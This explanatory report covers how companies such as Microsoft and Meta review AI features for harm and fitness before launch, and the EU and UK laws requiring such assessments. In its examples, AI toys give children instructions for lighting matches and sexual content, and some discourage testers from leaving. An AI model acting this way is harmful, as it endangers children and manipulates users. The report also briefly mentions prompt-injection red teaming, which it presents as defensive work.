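# Assessing harm and fitness for purpose before an AI feature is launched

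## What a pre-launch review is and who takes part

In a pre-launch review, a company examines an AI feature and decides whether to release it and in what form. An AI feature is a function offered to users that relies on one or more AI models, such as a chat assistant, a document summariser, an image generator or an agent that books appointments. The term covers everything the user encounters, including the interface, the data, the filters and any tools the model can operate. Reviewers assess whom the feature might harm and whether it serves the purpose the company offers it for. Large companies conduct many of these reviews. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

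### The feature and the model inside it

A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. One model can be used in many products. In 2025, the Singapore toymaker FoloToy was using GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in a talking teddy bear named Kumma, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), found that AI toys could hold disturbing conversations. Kumma gave details of how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex, and OpenAI suspended the toymaker, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Instructions for lighting a match are mildly useful to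 an adult who asks a chatbot, but a talking teddy bear gives them to a small child.

The way people use a product matters as much as who they are. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys the following year, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two that gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, a fault that a test of single questions would probably miss. FlowingData (2025) quotes a finding from the first round that two toys at times discouraged testers from leaving when the testers said they had to go, which a list of forbidden topics would not catch.

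The safeguards a company builds around a model can also make it safer. Microsoft first tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, and it produced some harmful images in response to hostile prompts. The team then added filters for prompts and finished images, and tested again. Microsoft offers the next version, MAI-Image-2, in two ways, with different safeguards for each. On Foundry, where outside developers build the model into their own products, Microsoft filters requests and outputs and applies stricter rules to images involving children. For consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator, its teams also add instructions that steer the model, automated checks on the finished pictures, and guidance for users.

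The same answer can be safe for one user and risky for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three then-leading models general questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate the answers on a seven-point safety scale. With no information about the user, the judge model rated the answers about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable person, with several problems such as debt, illness or isolation at once, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding personal details to the questions, including those that users said they would be likely to disclose, did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not formally validate the judge model against human raters, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size.

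An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harms arise from the way technical parts, people and institutions interact, and that work on the model alone can reduce hazards without reducing the harm people suffer. A review therefore has to start from the feature and the people who will use it, not from the model's test scores.

### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

Suppose a messaging app with 50 million users adds a tool that summarizes a person's unread messages in a few lines. Each user gets ten summaries a day, so the tool produces 500 million summaries daily. A tool's intended use is the task, users and setting for which the company offers it. This tool is intended to help people who have been away find out what friends, family and groups have written and whether anything needs a reply. Later calculations in this report use these invented figures.

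Most of the vocabulary for discussing such a tool comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, gives the usual definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. One hazard with the summariser is that the model could drop the word "not". Harm is the injury or damage that results. For example, a father writes that the babysitter should not give a second dose, the summary tells her to give it, and the child gets too much medicine.

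Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance people have to avoid the harm, in this case by opening the original message. Even rare errors become frequent when an app produces many summaries. An error in one summary in a million would occur 500 times a day in the invented app. Most of those errors would cause minor confusion, for example about dinner plans, but a few might involve a dose of medicine.

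ISO/IEC defines harm only as damage to people's health, property or the environment, which is too narrow for a tool that reads private conversations. A summary could expose a secret or attribute an insult to the wrong person without injuring anyone. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the British product regulator, the Office for Product Safety & Standards, has a more suitable definition, which includes mental, social and economic damage and can extend to the failure to deliver a benefit.

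A safeguard, which ISO/IEC calls a "risk reduction measure", is anything that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. The guide ranks safer design first, then guards, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the summariser, a design change would be to show messages about medicine word for word instead of paraphrasing them. A guard would be a second program that compares each summary with the originals and withholds any that do not match. Information, the weakest of these measures, would be a small-print warning that summaries may contain mistakes.

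Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Some risk always remains, and ISO/IEC considers a product safe if it is free of intolerable risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. Nobody can estimate residual risk without checking whether the safeguards work. In October 2026, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reported a watchdog group's finding that some of the product's protections for children did not work as intended.

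ISO/IEC also expects designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but that result from predictable human behaviour, including that of children, older people and people with disabilities. For example, the company should expect some users of the summariser to stop opening the originals.

### Why a review needs both questions

A feature can harm people because it works well. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost exactly like a real speaker, and the closer the match, the more useful it is to someone who wants to impersonate that speaker. In response to this risk, Microsoft restricted which customers could have the service, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in making the voice, according to its announcement of the second version of its Responsible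 AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI.

An AI product can fail some of its users even when nobody attacks or tampers with it. The same announcement describes a March 2020 academic study, which found that speech-to-text products across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft concluded that its own pre-release testing had not accounted well enough for the variety of people's speech. A review limited to how outsiders might abuse the product would not have caught this problem.

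Harm and fitness for purpose overlap, since a wrong transcript or summary can do damage, and fixing a problem with one can worsen the other. When Microsoft's team found that MAI-Image-1 might put children into pictures whose prompts had not explicitly asked for them, it made the filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft decided that the gain in child safety justified this. That is a reasonable judgement, but a company can make it only if it has measured both effects.

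### The steps of a review

Companies use different names for the stages, but the order is much the same.

1. Sorting: staff establish what the feature does and how much scrutiny it needs.
2. Impact assessment: the team writes down the feature's uses, the people it affects, its possible harms and the measures against them.
3. Testing: testers measure how well the feature performs and how well its safeguards hold, partly by attacking it.
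4. Decision: someone with authority releases the feature, limits it, or holds it back.
5. Monitoring: after launch the company watches for failures and reports of harm, and changes the feature accordingly.

Copilot Health, a Microsoft product that answers health questions using a person's own records and data from wearable devices, went through all of these. The feature got a more intensive review because health information is sensitive. The team identified the risks of giving answers that were not based on credible medical sources and of answering without knowing enough about the user. For example, a person who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, though it could change the advice.

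Clinical and safety experts helped design automated tests, and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also changed the product so that it asks follow-up questions and favours credible sources. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States and kept collecting feedback. Microsoft's account is a good guide to the order of work but includes no test scores, so an outsider cannot tell from it how safe or useful the product was.

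In practice, teams repeat these steps. When a test fails, the team returns to the design, and any new safeguard must also be tested. Microsoft describes a similar process for Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites. The team looked for privacy risks and for prompt injection, in which text on a web page acts as an instruction to the model. It staged realistic attacks, added several layers of protection, and launched the feature as a preview.

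### Who does the work

The product team that builds the feature also does much of the review. It knows the design best, but it usually has a launch date to meet. Central reviewers work outside that team and apply the same rules across the company. At Microsoft, this is mainly the job of the Office of Responsible AI, which advises on the more sensitive cases.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) builds the exercise around the same two concerns as the whole review: whether a system serves people's interests and whether it could harm them. Specialists are scarce, and Microsoft's central AI Red Team concentrates on new, high-impact technology. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with nearly 2,500 products and features reviewed over a partly overlapping year. This suggests that the central team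 never tests most launches, though product teams can run their own attacks.

For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the red team and central reviewers together identified the main risks, and Cowork's developers then ran the evaluations. Outside specialists can supply knowledge that these groups lack. Microsoft brought in a sociolinguist to improve its speech-to-text testing only after an academic study had appeared, and concluded that such experts should be involved early.

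Lawyers work out which legal duties apply and what records the company must keep. Executives settle disputes and are accountable for the result. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council, led by its president and its chief technology officer, which holds quarterly oversight meetings, and a board committee also follows the programme. Amazon has published a more explicit chain of command, though for its most capable models and not for individual features. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a finding that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold goes to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders review the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The same assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge those leaders.

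### Where the practice comes from

Written assessments before decisions are older than AI. In the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the US Congress required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. Privacy officials later adapted the method, and in 2002 Congress required federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems that handle personal data. The vocabulary of hazards and risks came from product safety. In the first edition of its guide, ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. At the time, it counted only physical injury and damage to health or property as harm, a definition written with products such as helmets and floor coverings in mind.

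Technology companies, including Google, began to publish principles for AI around 2018. Words such as "fairness" and "accountability" gave engineers little practical guidance, so companies added internal rules. Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018 and introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in the autumn of 2019. In 2022, it published a template for impact assessments and the second version of the standard, which broke each principle into goals and each goal into required steps. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023. The latest revision has separate requirements for models, the platforms developers build on, and the applications people use.

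## Deciding how much review a feature gets

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day. Protti, chief compliance and privacy officer for product at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year across all its products, not only AI. Neither company could review every launch as Microsoft did Copilot Health, which more than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate. If a thorough review took one person four weeks, 2,500 launches would occupy more than 200 full-time reviewers, and 20,000 launches would occupy about 1,800.

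A reworded greeting in a chat assistant does not need a month of testing, while a tool that reads medical records may need several. Companies therefore sort launches by risk first, usually based on the product team's own description of the feature. The risk tier determines which rules the team must follow, who tests the feature, and whether anyone outside the team reviews it. Later steps can correct a weak test or a careless impact assessment, but a feature wrongly placed in the lowest tier may never reach anyone who would notice the problem.

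The amount of new code is a poor guide to a feature's risk. It makes more sense to ask how many people the feature reaches, how bad its worst plausible error would be, whether a user could notice and undo that error, and what the feature can do without the user's approval. A public feed is one of the most ordinary things a social media company can build, but *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an essay for the US advocacy group EPIC, describes how Meta's chatbot service published users' questions and its answers on one. Many users did not realise this, and some had asked about a skin rash, a relationship or an ongoing legal case. The invented message summariser reaches 50 million people and can garble a message about medicine, so it deserves more scrutiny than its modest purpose suggests.

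### What a wrong sort costs

If a risky feature gets a light review, the people best placed to find its faults never see it. The summariser's developers might truthfully report that it shortens text, collects no new data, and shows each summary only to the person who received the messages. A company could class it as low-risk based on those answers, and the team would test whether the summaries read well. Probably nobody would test it on messages about doses, because nobody would have asked what people write about in family chats.

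Too much review is also a mistake, because reviewers who spend three weeks on a harmless change cannot spend them on a dangerous one. The delay can also hurt users if the launch fixes a problem or adds a protection, and safety features do go through these reviews. When trivial changes require heavy procedures, product teams learn to describe their work in whatever way gets them the shorter form.

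Managers find out much sooner when a feature gets too much review than when it gets too little. A team with a stalled launch complains the same day, but a missed risk produces no complaint until it hurts someone, and perhaps not even then if nobody traces the harm back to the feature. A company that adjusts how much review it assigns in response to complaints will therefore tend to assign less.

Stricter sorting rules catch more dangerous launches but also send more harmless ones to full review. Suppose a company has 2,000 launches a year, of which 100 could do serious harm. Its rules send 90 of the dangerous launches to full review, along with 10% of the 1,900 harmless ones. That makes 280 full reviews and ten missed dangers. Stricter rules might catch 98 of the dangerous launches but also send 30% of the harmless ones to full review, which makes 668 full reviews and two missed dangers.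 The company would do almost 50 extra reviews for each additional danger it caught. That is easier to justify if the danger is a child's overdose than if it is an embarrassing picture. Better questions could reduce both missed dangers and unnecessary reviews, which is why the design of the questionnaire matters more than the strictness of the cut-off.

### Microsoft's questions and routes

During the year to June 2026, Microsoft updated the rules it uses to assign risk levels. An employee now answers a few factual questions about a planned launch, and software uses the answers to direct the team to requirements meant to suit that launch. The company wants non-experts to understand the initial risk profile of what they are building. It also added quality control to check that the assessments are suitably tailored.

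It is sensible to ask developers for facts, because a reviewer can verify in the product the answer to a question such as "Can the feature send messages on the user's behalf?" If the question is "Is this feature high-risk?", a developer trying to meet a launch date has a reason to say no. Automatic routing also means that two teams with the same answers receive the same requirements, regardless of who reviews them.

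A questionnaire covers only what its writers thought of, and its answers go out of date. The summariser's team might add a memory of past conversations six weeks after stating that the feature had none. A company therefore needs a rule for when a team must answer again, such as when the feature gains a new capability, a new group of users or a new underlying model. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set up an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to address risks that no question yet covers. Its staff examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate a computer, and advise teams before formal policy exists.

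Microsoft sends a launch to its Sensitive Uses programme if foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
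- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights. The example is computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble.

The criteria cover foreseeable misuse, so a team cannot avoid them by describing a harmless intended use. The summariser is meant for catching up on chats, but a parent could easily rely on it for a message about medicine. One reviewer might decide that this meets the injury criterion, while another might disagree because the original message is one tap away. Factual questions can draw attention to such a case, but a person still has to judge it.

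Microsoft appears to read the criteria broadly. Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified because of its agentic capabilities, meaning that it carries out multi-step tasks rather than just answering questions. Microsoft does not link these capabilities to a particular criterion in its account of the case. Managing calendars is much less consequential than rationing healthcare, but an agent with access to a workplace's email could plausibly affect someone's job.

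A Sensitive Use can still go ahead, but the team must notify the Office of Responsible AI and take additional steps, according to Microsoft's voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The office also keeps a list of Restricted Uses, which it updates periodically, and sets specific limits on them, typically on development or deployment. These limits can amount to a ban. For example, Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application in a restricted category, whether for its own staff or on its websites and products. In their impact assessments, teams also consider unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that they did not design or evaluate the system for, or that they recommend customers avoid.

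A feature's risk rating matters most for testing. As of April 2025, product teams at Microsoft generally attacked their own models and products to test them, and reviewers checked that work when assessing whether they were ready to launch. If the company had designated a product high-risk, the central AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tested it instead. If a feature were rated too low, only colleagues of the people who built it would attack it manually.

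The Sensitive Uses programme received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. That leaves an average of roughly 240 a year before July 2025, so the yearly caseload has nearly doubled. Microsoft attributes more than 30% of the latest cases to agents, including those that operate a computer, and to autonomy in productivity tools. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, so the total overstates the number of sensitive consumer features. Even if all 450 were among the nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, fewer than a fifth of those launches would have met the criteria.

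### The 2026 version of Microsoft's Standard

Microsoft restructured its Responsible AI Standard in the same year and made sorting part of the rules. Core requirements apply to every AI technology of a given type, such as an application. Scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as agents or the most capable models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has capabilities or uses that call for additional assessment and safeguards. In effect, the answers determine which other rules a team must read.

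One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers open-ended conversation, memory, and personalisation that persists between sessions. It requires developers to use techniques to prevent the system from behaving like a human and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Sorting by subject matter alone could miss products that need these rules, such as the toys that discouraged testers from leaving.

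More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams helped write the new Standard, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives adaptability as the main reason for the design, since the company can revise a scenario requirement as capabilities and risks change while the core requirements stay in force. The drawback is that the design relies heavily on teams recognising which scenario applies to their product. A team that does not realise its shopping assistant counts as an agent would follow the core rules but miss the ones written for agents.

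### Meta's move from human to automated review

Until 2025, people did almost all of the risk assessment at Meta, and an update could not go out to billions of users until they had approved it. That May, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had seen internal documents and talked to current and former staff.

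In the process those documents describe, the product team fills in a questionnaire about the project and, in most cases, then receives an "instant decision" that identifies areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The team must verify that it has met the requirements before it launches. People still review some projects, for example those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

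As Allyn and Bond describe Protti's explanation, the 90% figure covers both automating the reviews and giving product teams more say over the risks of their updates. Anyone judging the plan would want to know how much of the 90% would be handled by software that applies fixed rules, and how much by engineers who decide that no review is necessary.

Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents suggested a wider scope, since the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. These positions are compatible if most decisions about young people's accounts are routine, such as whether a new screen respects an existing age limit, but not if software also handles the hard decisions. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to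 stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said the system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as requirements for deleting data. A person takes over if the software flags an issue or the rules do not cover it.

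Sherman's description is more reassuring than NPR's because a written rule about deletion gives the same result every time, and a critic can read it and object. A model that judges whether a new feature might harm teenagers can handle far more cases, but it can also make errors that don't appear in any written rule. Sherman also says the system refers anything it cannot settle to a human reviewer, whereas according to the internal documents, the product team chose whether to involve one.

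In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. In a memo quoted in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), Protti told staff that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had produced more accurate and reliable results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation, not AI, so ordinary software and better procedures may explain some of the change. It adds that the affected teams seem to have been responsible for complying with a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, under which Meta paid $5 billion and accepted independent privacy audits every other year until 2039.

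By March 2026 Meta described AI as the core of the programme. Protti wrote that AI does a first pass "in most cases", while experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential problems. The system fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements, and scans product proposals and code for possible problems before testing begins. Meta's stated goal is for manual processes to become the fallback rather than the default.

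Scanning early is better than having somebody complete a form the week before launch, because a design is easier to change than a finished product. Pre-filled documents are less clearly beneficial. If AI describes the feature and AI then assesses that description, the assessment can miss whatever the description omits. An expert who double-checks the assessment against the same description will not find the omission either. It is also unclear from Protti's account whether experts check every first pass or only some of them. With tens of thousands of reviews a year, this greatly affects how thorough the double-checking can be.

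### The case against automated sorting at Meta

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, raises the most practical objection. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen self-assessments turn into box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger thought reviews could become more efficient and did not oppose automation as such, but he expected the quality of reviews to suffer if Meta pushed automation too far.

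This objection applies fully when the product team decides whether to call in a human. It applies less to Sherman's version, in which the system refers difficult cases, though the team still supplies the answers. A rule that certain answers always lead to human review, whatever the team prefers, would remove much of the problem. Microsoft's Sensitive Use criteria work roughly this way.

A current employee close to the reviews told NPR that human reviewers contribute a sense of "how things can go wrong". A former executive argued that faster launches with less opposition would mean more risk. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, because people can do only so much in the time available. She also thought people would need to check the systems.

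Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue, more fundamentally, that AI reproduces patterns, so a system that learned from Meta's past assessments would copy the company's past standards. They add that it would miss new risks and lack the understanding of social context that a good assessment needs. They want regulators to require assessments, independent experts to examine them, and companies to publish them.

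A current model can read a product proposal and suggest ways to misuse it that appear in no earlier file, so the essay's claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. Its point about inherited standards is better, because a company that tunes its system to agree with past decisions will reproduce past leniency, and high agreement will look like success. In the essay's most disturbing example, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved internal rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. That was a failure of human review, so anyone comparing automated with human review cannot assume that the humans were right.

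### How to tell whether a sort works

Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people do not assess. This is the right kind of check, but its value depends on how Meta does it. The auditors should draw launches at random from the low-risk group and review them fully, without seeing the software's decision. Their main measure should be the share of these launches that needed full review.

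Overall accuracy would be misleading. In the invented company with 2,000 launches, 100 of them dangerous, software that labelled every launch low-risk would be right 95% of the time but miss all the dangerous ones. Small samples mislead too. If auditors reviewed 100 low-risk launches and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 60 dangerous launches out of 2,000. If they reviewed 300 and found no mistakes, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, or 20 launches.

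Random samples contain few dangerous launches, so a company should also test the system on known ones. It could submit lightly disguised descriptions of past features that caused harm and count how many the system sends to a human. Auditors should compare questionnaire answers with the finished product, because a false answer can lead to the wrong level of review even if the rules are perfect. Two experts should independently review some of the same cases. If they often disagree with each other, their disagreement with the software is weaker evidence that the software is wrong. After launch, the company should record which review tier each harmful feature had been assigned to.

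Neither Microsoft's account of its routing nor Meta's account of its AI reviews includes results of this kind. Microsoft mentions quality control but doesn't say how many launches it moved to a different tier. Protti describes the new process as faster and more accurate but gives no error rate for the software or for the people who did the work before. Both systems may work well, but readers can't tell from the published descriptions.

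Meta has given such figures for content moderation, a related task. In November 2026 it said that its newer AI systems for deciding whether posts break the rules made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees disputed the systems' quality and said they handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. An average can hide such failures, but the figures still give critics something specific to challenge. Risk review is harder to measure because a platform has far fewer launches than posts, and because nobody appeals an approval as users can appeal a wrong removal.

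Incident counts are a poor guide to how much review a feature needs. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to Meta's code rose by 220% in a year and features reaching users by 36%, while major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. If these figures cover the same period, incidents per feature barely changed. The increases show why reviewers feel pressed, but the incident count mixes outages with privacy failures and does not separate features that a person reviewed from those that software cleared.

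Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025) assesses each of the company's very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It covers whole services, such as YouTube, rather than individual features, so even a sound assessment does not show how Google decides which launches need a closer look. The law also involves outside auditors. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists recommendations on the company's duty to assess risk, so the assessment process has itself been audited.

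## When the law requires an assessment before launch

A company sets its own rules for how closely to examine most features, but for some the law also requires a written assessment before release. Consumer features in Europe can face three such requirements, under data protection law, the EU's rules for very large platforms, and the UK's online safety law. Each covers different harms, so one feature could need all three assessments or none.

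### Personal data: GDPR Article 35

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before a company uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. New technology makes a high risk more likely. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives generative AI as an example in *ICO launches first action against GenAI use* and adds that using children's data also points to high risk. A company always needs an assessment for some activities, including large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records.

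The document must contain at least four things:

1. a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why
2. an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures that will address those risks.

For the hypothetical message summariser, the description would cover which messages go to which model and how long anyone keeps them. To show necessity, the team would have to explain why the tool summarises every chat and not only those the user picks. The risks would include exposing a secret. They could also include someone taking the wrong dose of medicine after a summary drops the word "not", because the regulation's preamble lists physical damage among the possible results of using personal data. A privacy team might easily overlook this risk because it doesn't involve a data leak.

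The company does not have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone unless a regulator demands it. Under Article 36, however, the company must consult the regulator before it starts if the assessment indicates that the risk would still be high after safeguards. A company that wants to launch on time therefore has a reason to rate the remaining risk just below "high". If the assessment is missing or inadequate, an EU regulator can fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using the data.

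The duty can apply long before a feature exists. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out any required assessment before using personal data to develop its model PaLM 2.

### Very large platforms: Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 34, these services must assess their systemic risks every year and before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to children or to people's physical and mental health. The assessment must consider how severe and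 how probable each risk is, and how the service's design contributes to it.

The Act does not define "critical impact". The company is the first to judge whether the term applies to its own function, and outsiders may never learn that it decided no assessment was necessary.

The Commission can ask for the assessment and the documents behind it. The public sees a version later, because platforms publish their risk assessments once a year, along with reports from outside auditors. A function that a platform launches in January might not appear in a public report until the end of the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

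The pre-launch duty has worked quickly at least once. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks first, which is much easier to establish than whether an assessment was adequate. The Commission requested information on 17 April and opened proceedings on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, according to the dates in the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. In August the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok.

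In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. It classified ChatGPT as a search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply, Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The deadline is in January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI could therefore add a function with a critical impact in early December 2026 without an Article 34 assessment, but would need one in February 2027.

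Article 34 does not cover assistants with fewer users unless they are part of a designated service. It does not cover private messages either, because the platform rules concern content that people share with the public. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the app's public channels. If the message summariser worked only on private chats, it would probably need no assessment under Article 34, even with 50 million users.

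### Significant changes: the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which people can encounter content from other users, including many messaging apps. It applies to services of any size. Each provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content, and another of the risks to children if they are likely to use the service. As the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, the provider must update the assessment before significantly changing the service.

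The illegal content assessment must estimate how likely users are to encounter each of the main kinds of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and how likely criminals are to use the service for the most serious offences. It must also cover how the service's functions affect these risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes risk profiles that providers must take into account. In its *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026), Ofcom recommends that providers review the assessment at least once a year and requires them to update it whenever Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant profile.

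Many early assessments lacked basic information. Of 104 that Ofcom reviewed, 69 did not name the person responsible, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Ofcom said it would monitor whether providers assess the risks properly before they add generative AI.

Ofcom can demand an assessment, but the public usually cannot see it. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for Meta's assessments of risks to children, explaining in *Meta's children risk assessments* that it may not disclose information it obtains about a business as a regulator unless the business consents or a specific legal exception applies. At that time, it had not penalised Meta over its duty to assess risks to children. In October 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Meta had complied with its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children (Ofcom, *Investigation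 into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to cut a service off from advertisers and payment providers, or to have it blocked in the UK.

The Act is poorly suited to chatbots that a person uses alone. In February 2026 Ofcom said that the law limited its ability to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex reported in *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). The same image generator could therefore need an assessment if it is part of a social network but not if it is a separate app.

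### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the most demanding pre-market duties of any law discussed here, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. Before selling such a system, its provider must run a risk management process, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this check itself. The process resembles a full pre-launch review because it covers both how well the system performs and whom it might hurt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

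These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
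| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The first two dates and the last match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendments. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives both December dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The postponement did not change the start date of the transparency duties, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

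Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Most assistants, summarisers and image tools fall outside it, because the list depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. A tool that ranks job applicants for an employer is high-risk, but a chatbot that helps an applicant polish a CV probably isn't. The list also covers a banking app that scores a customer's creditworthiness, though probably not one that only sorts last month's spending into categories. The message summariser is outside the list, even if it misstates a message about medicine.

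Health assistants and toys are harder to classify. A health assistant could count as a medical device if the company offers it for diagnosis, but probably not if the company offers it for general information. EU safety law covers toys, but the AI in a toy is high-risk only if the toy needs approval from an independent body, and many toys do not. The talking teddy bear that explained how to light matches might therefore fall outside the high-risk duties even after 2028. Because classification depends so much on the stated intended use, companies have a legal reason to word it narrowly.

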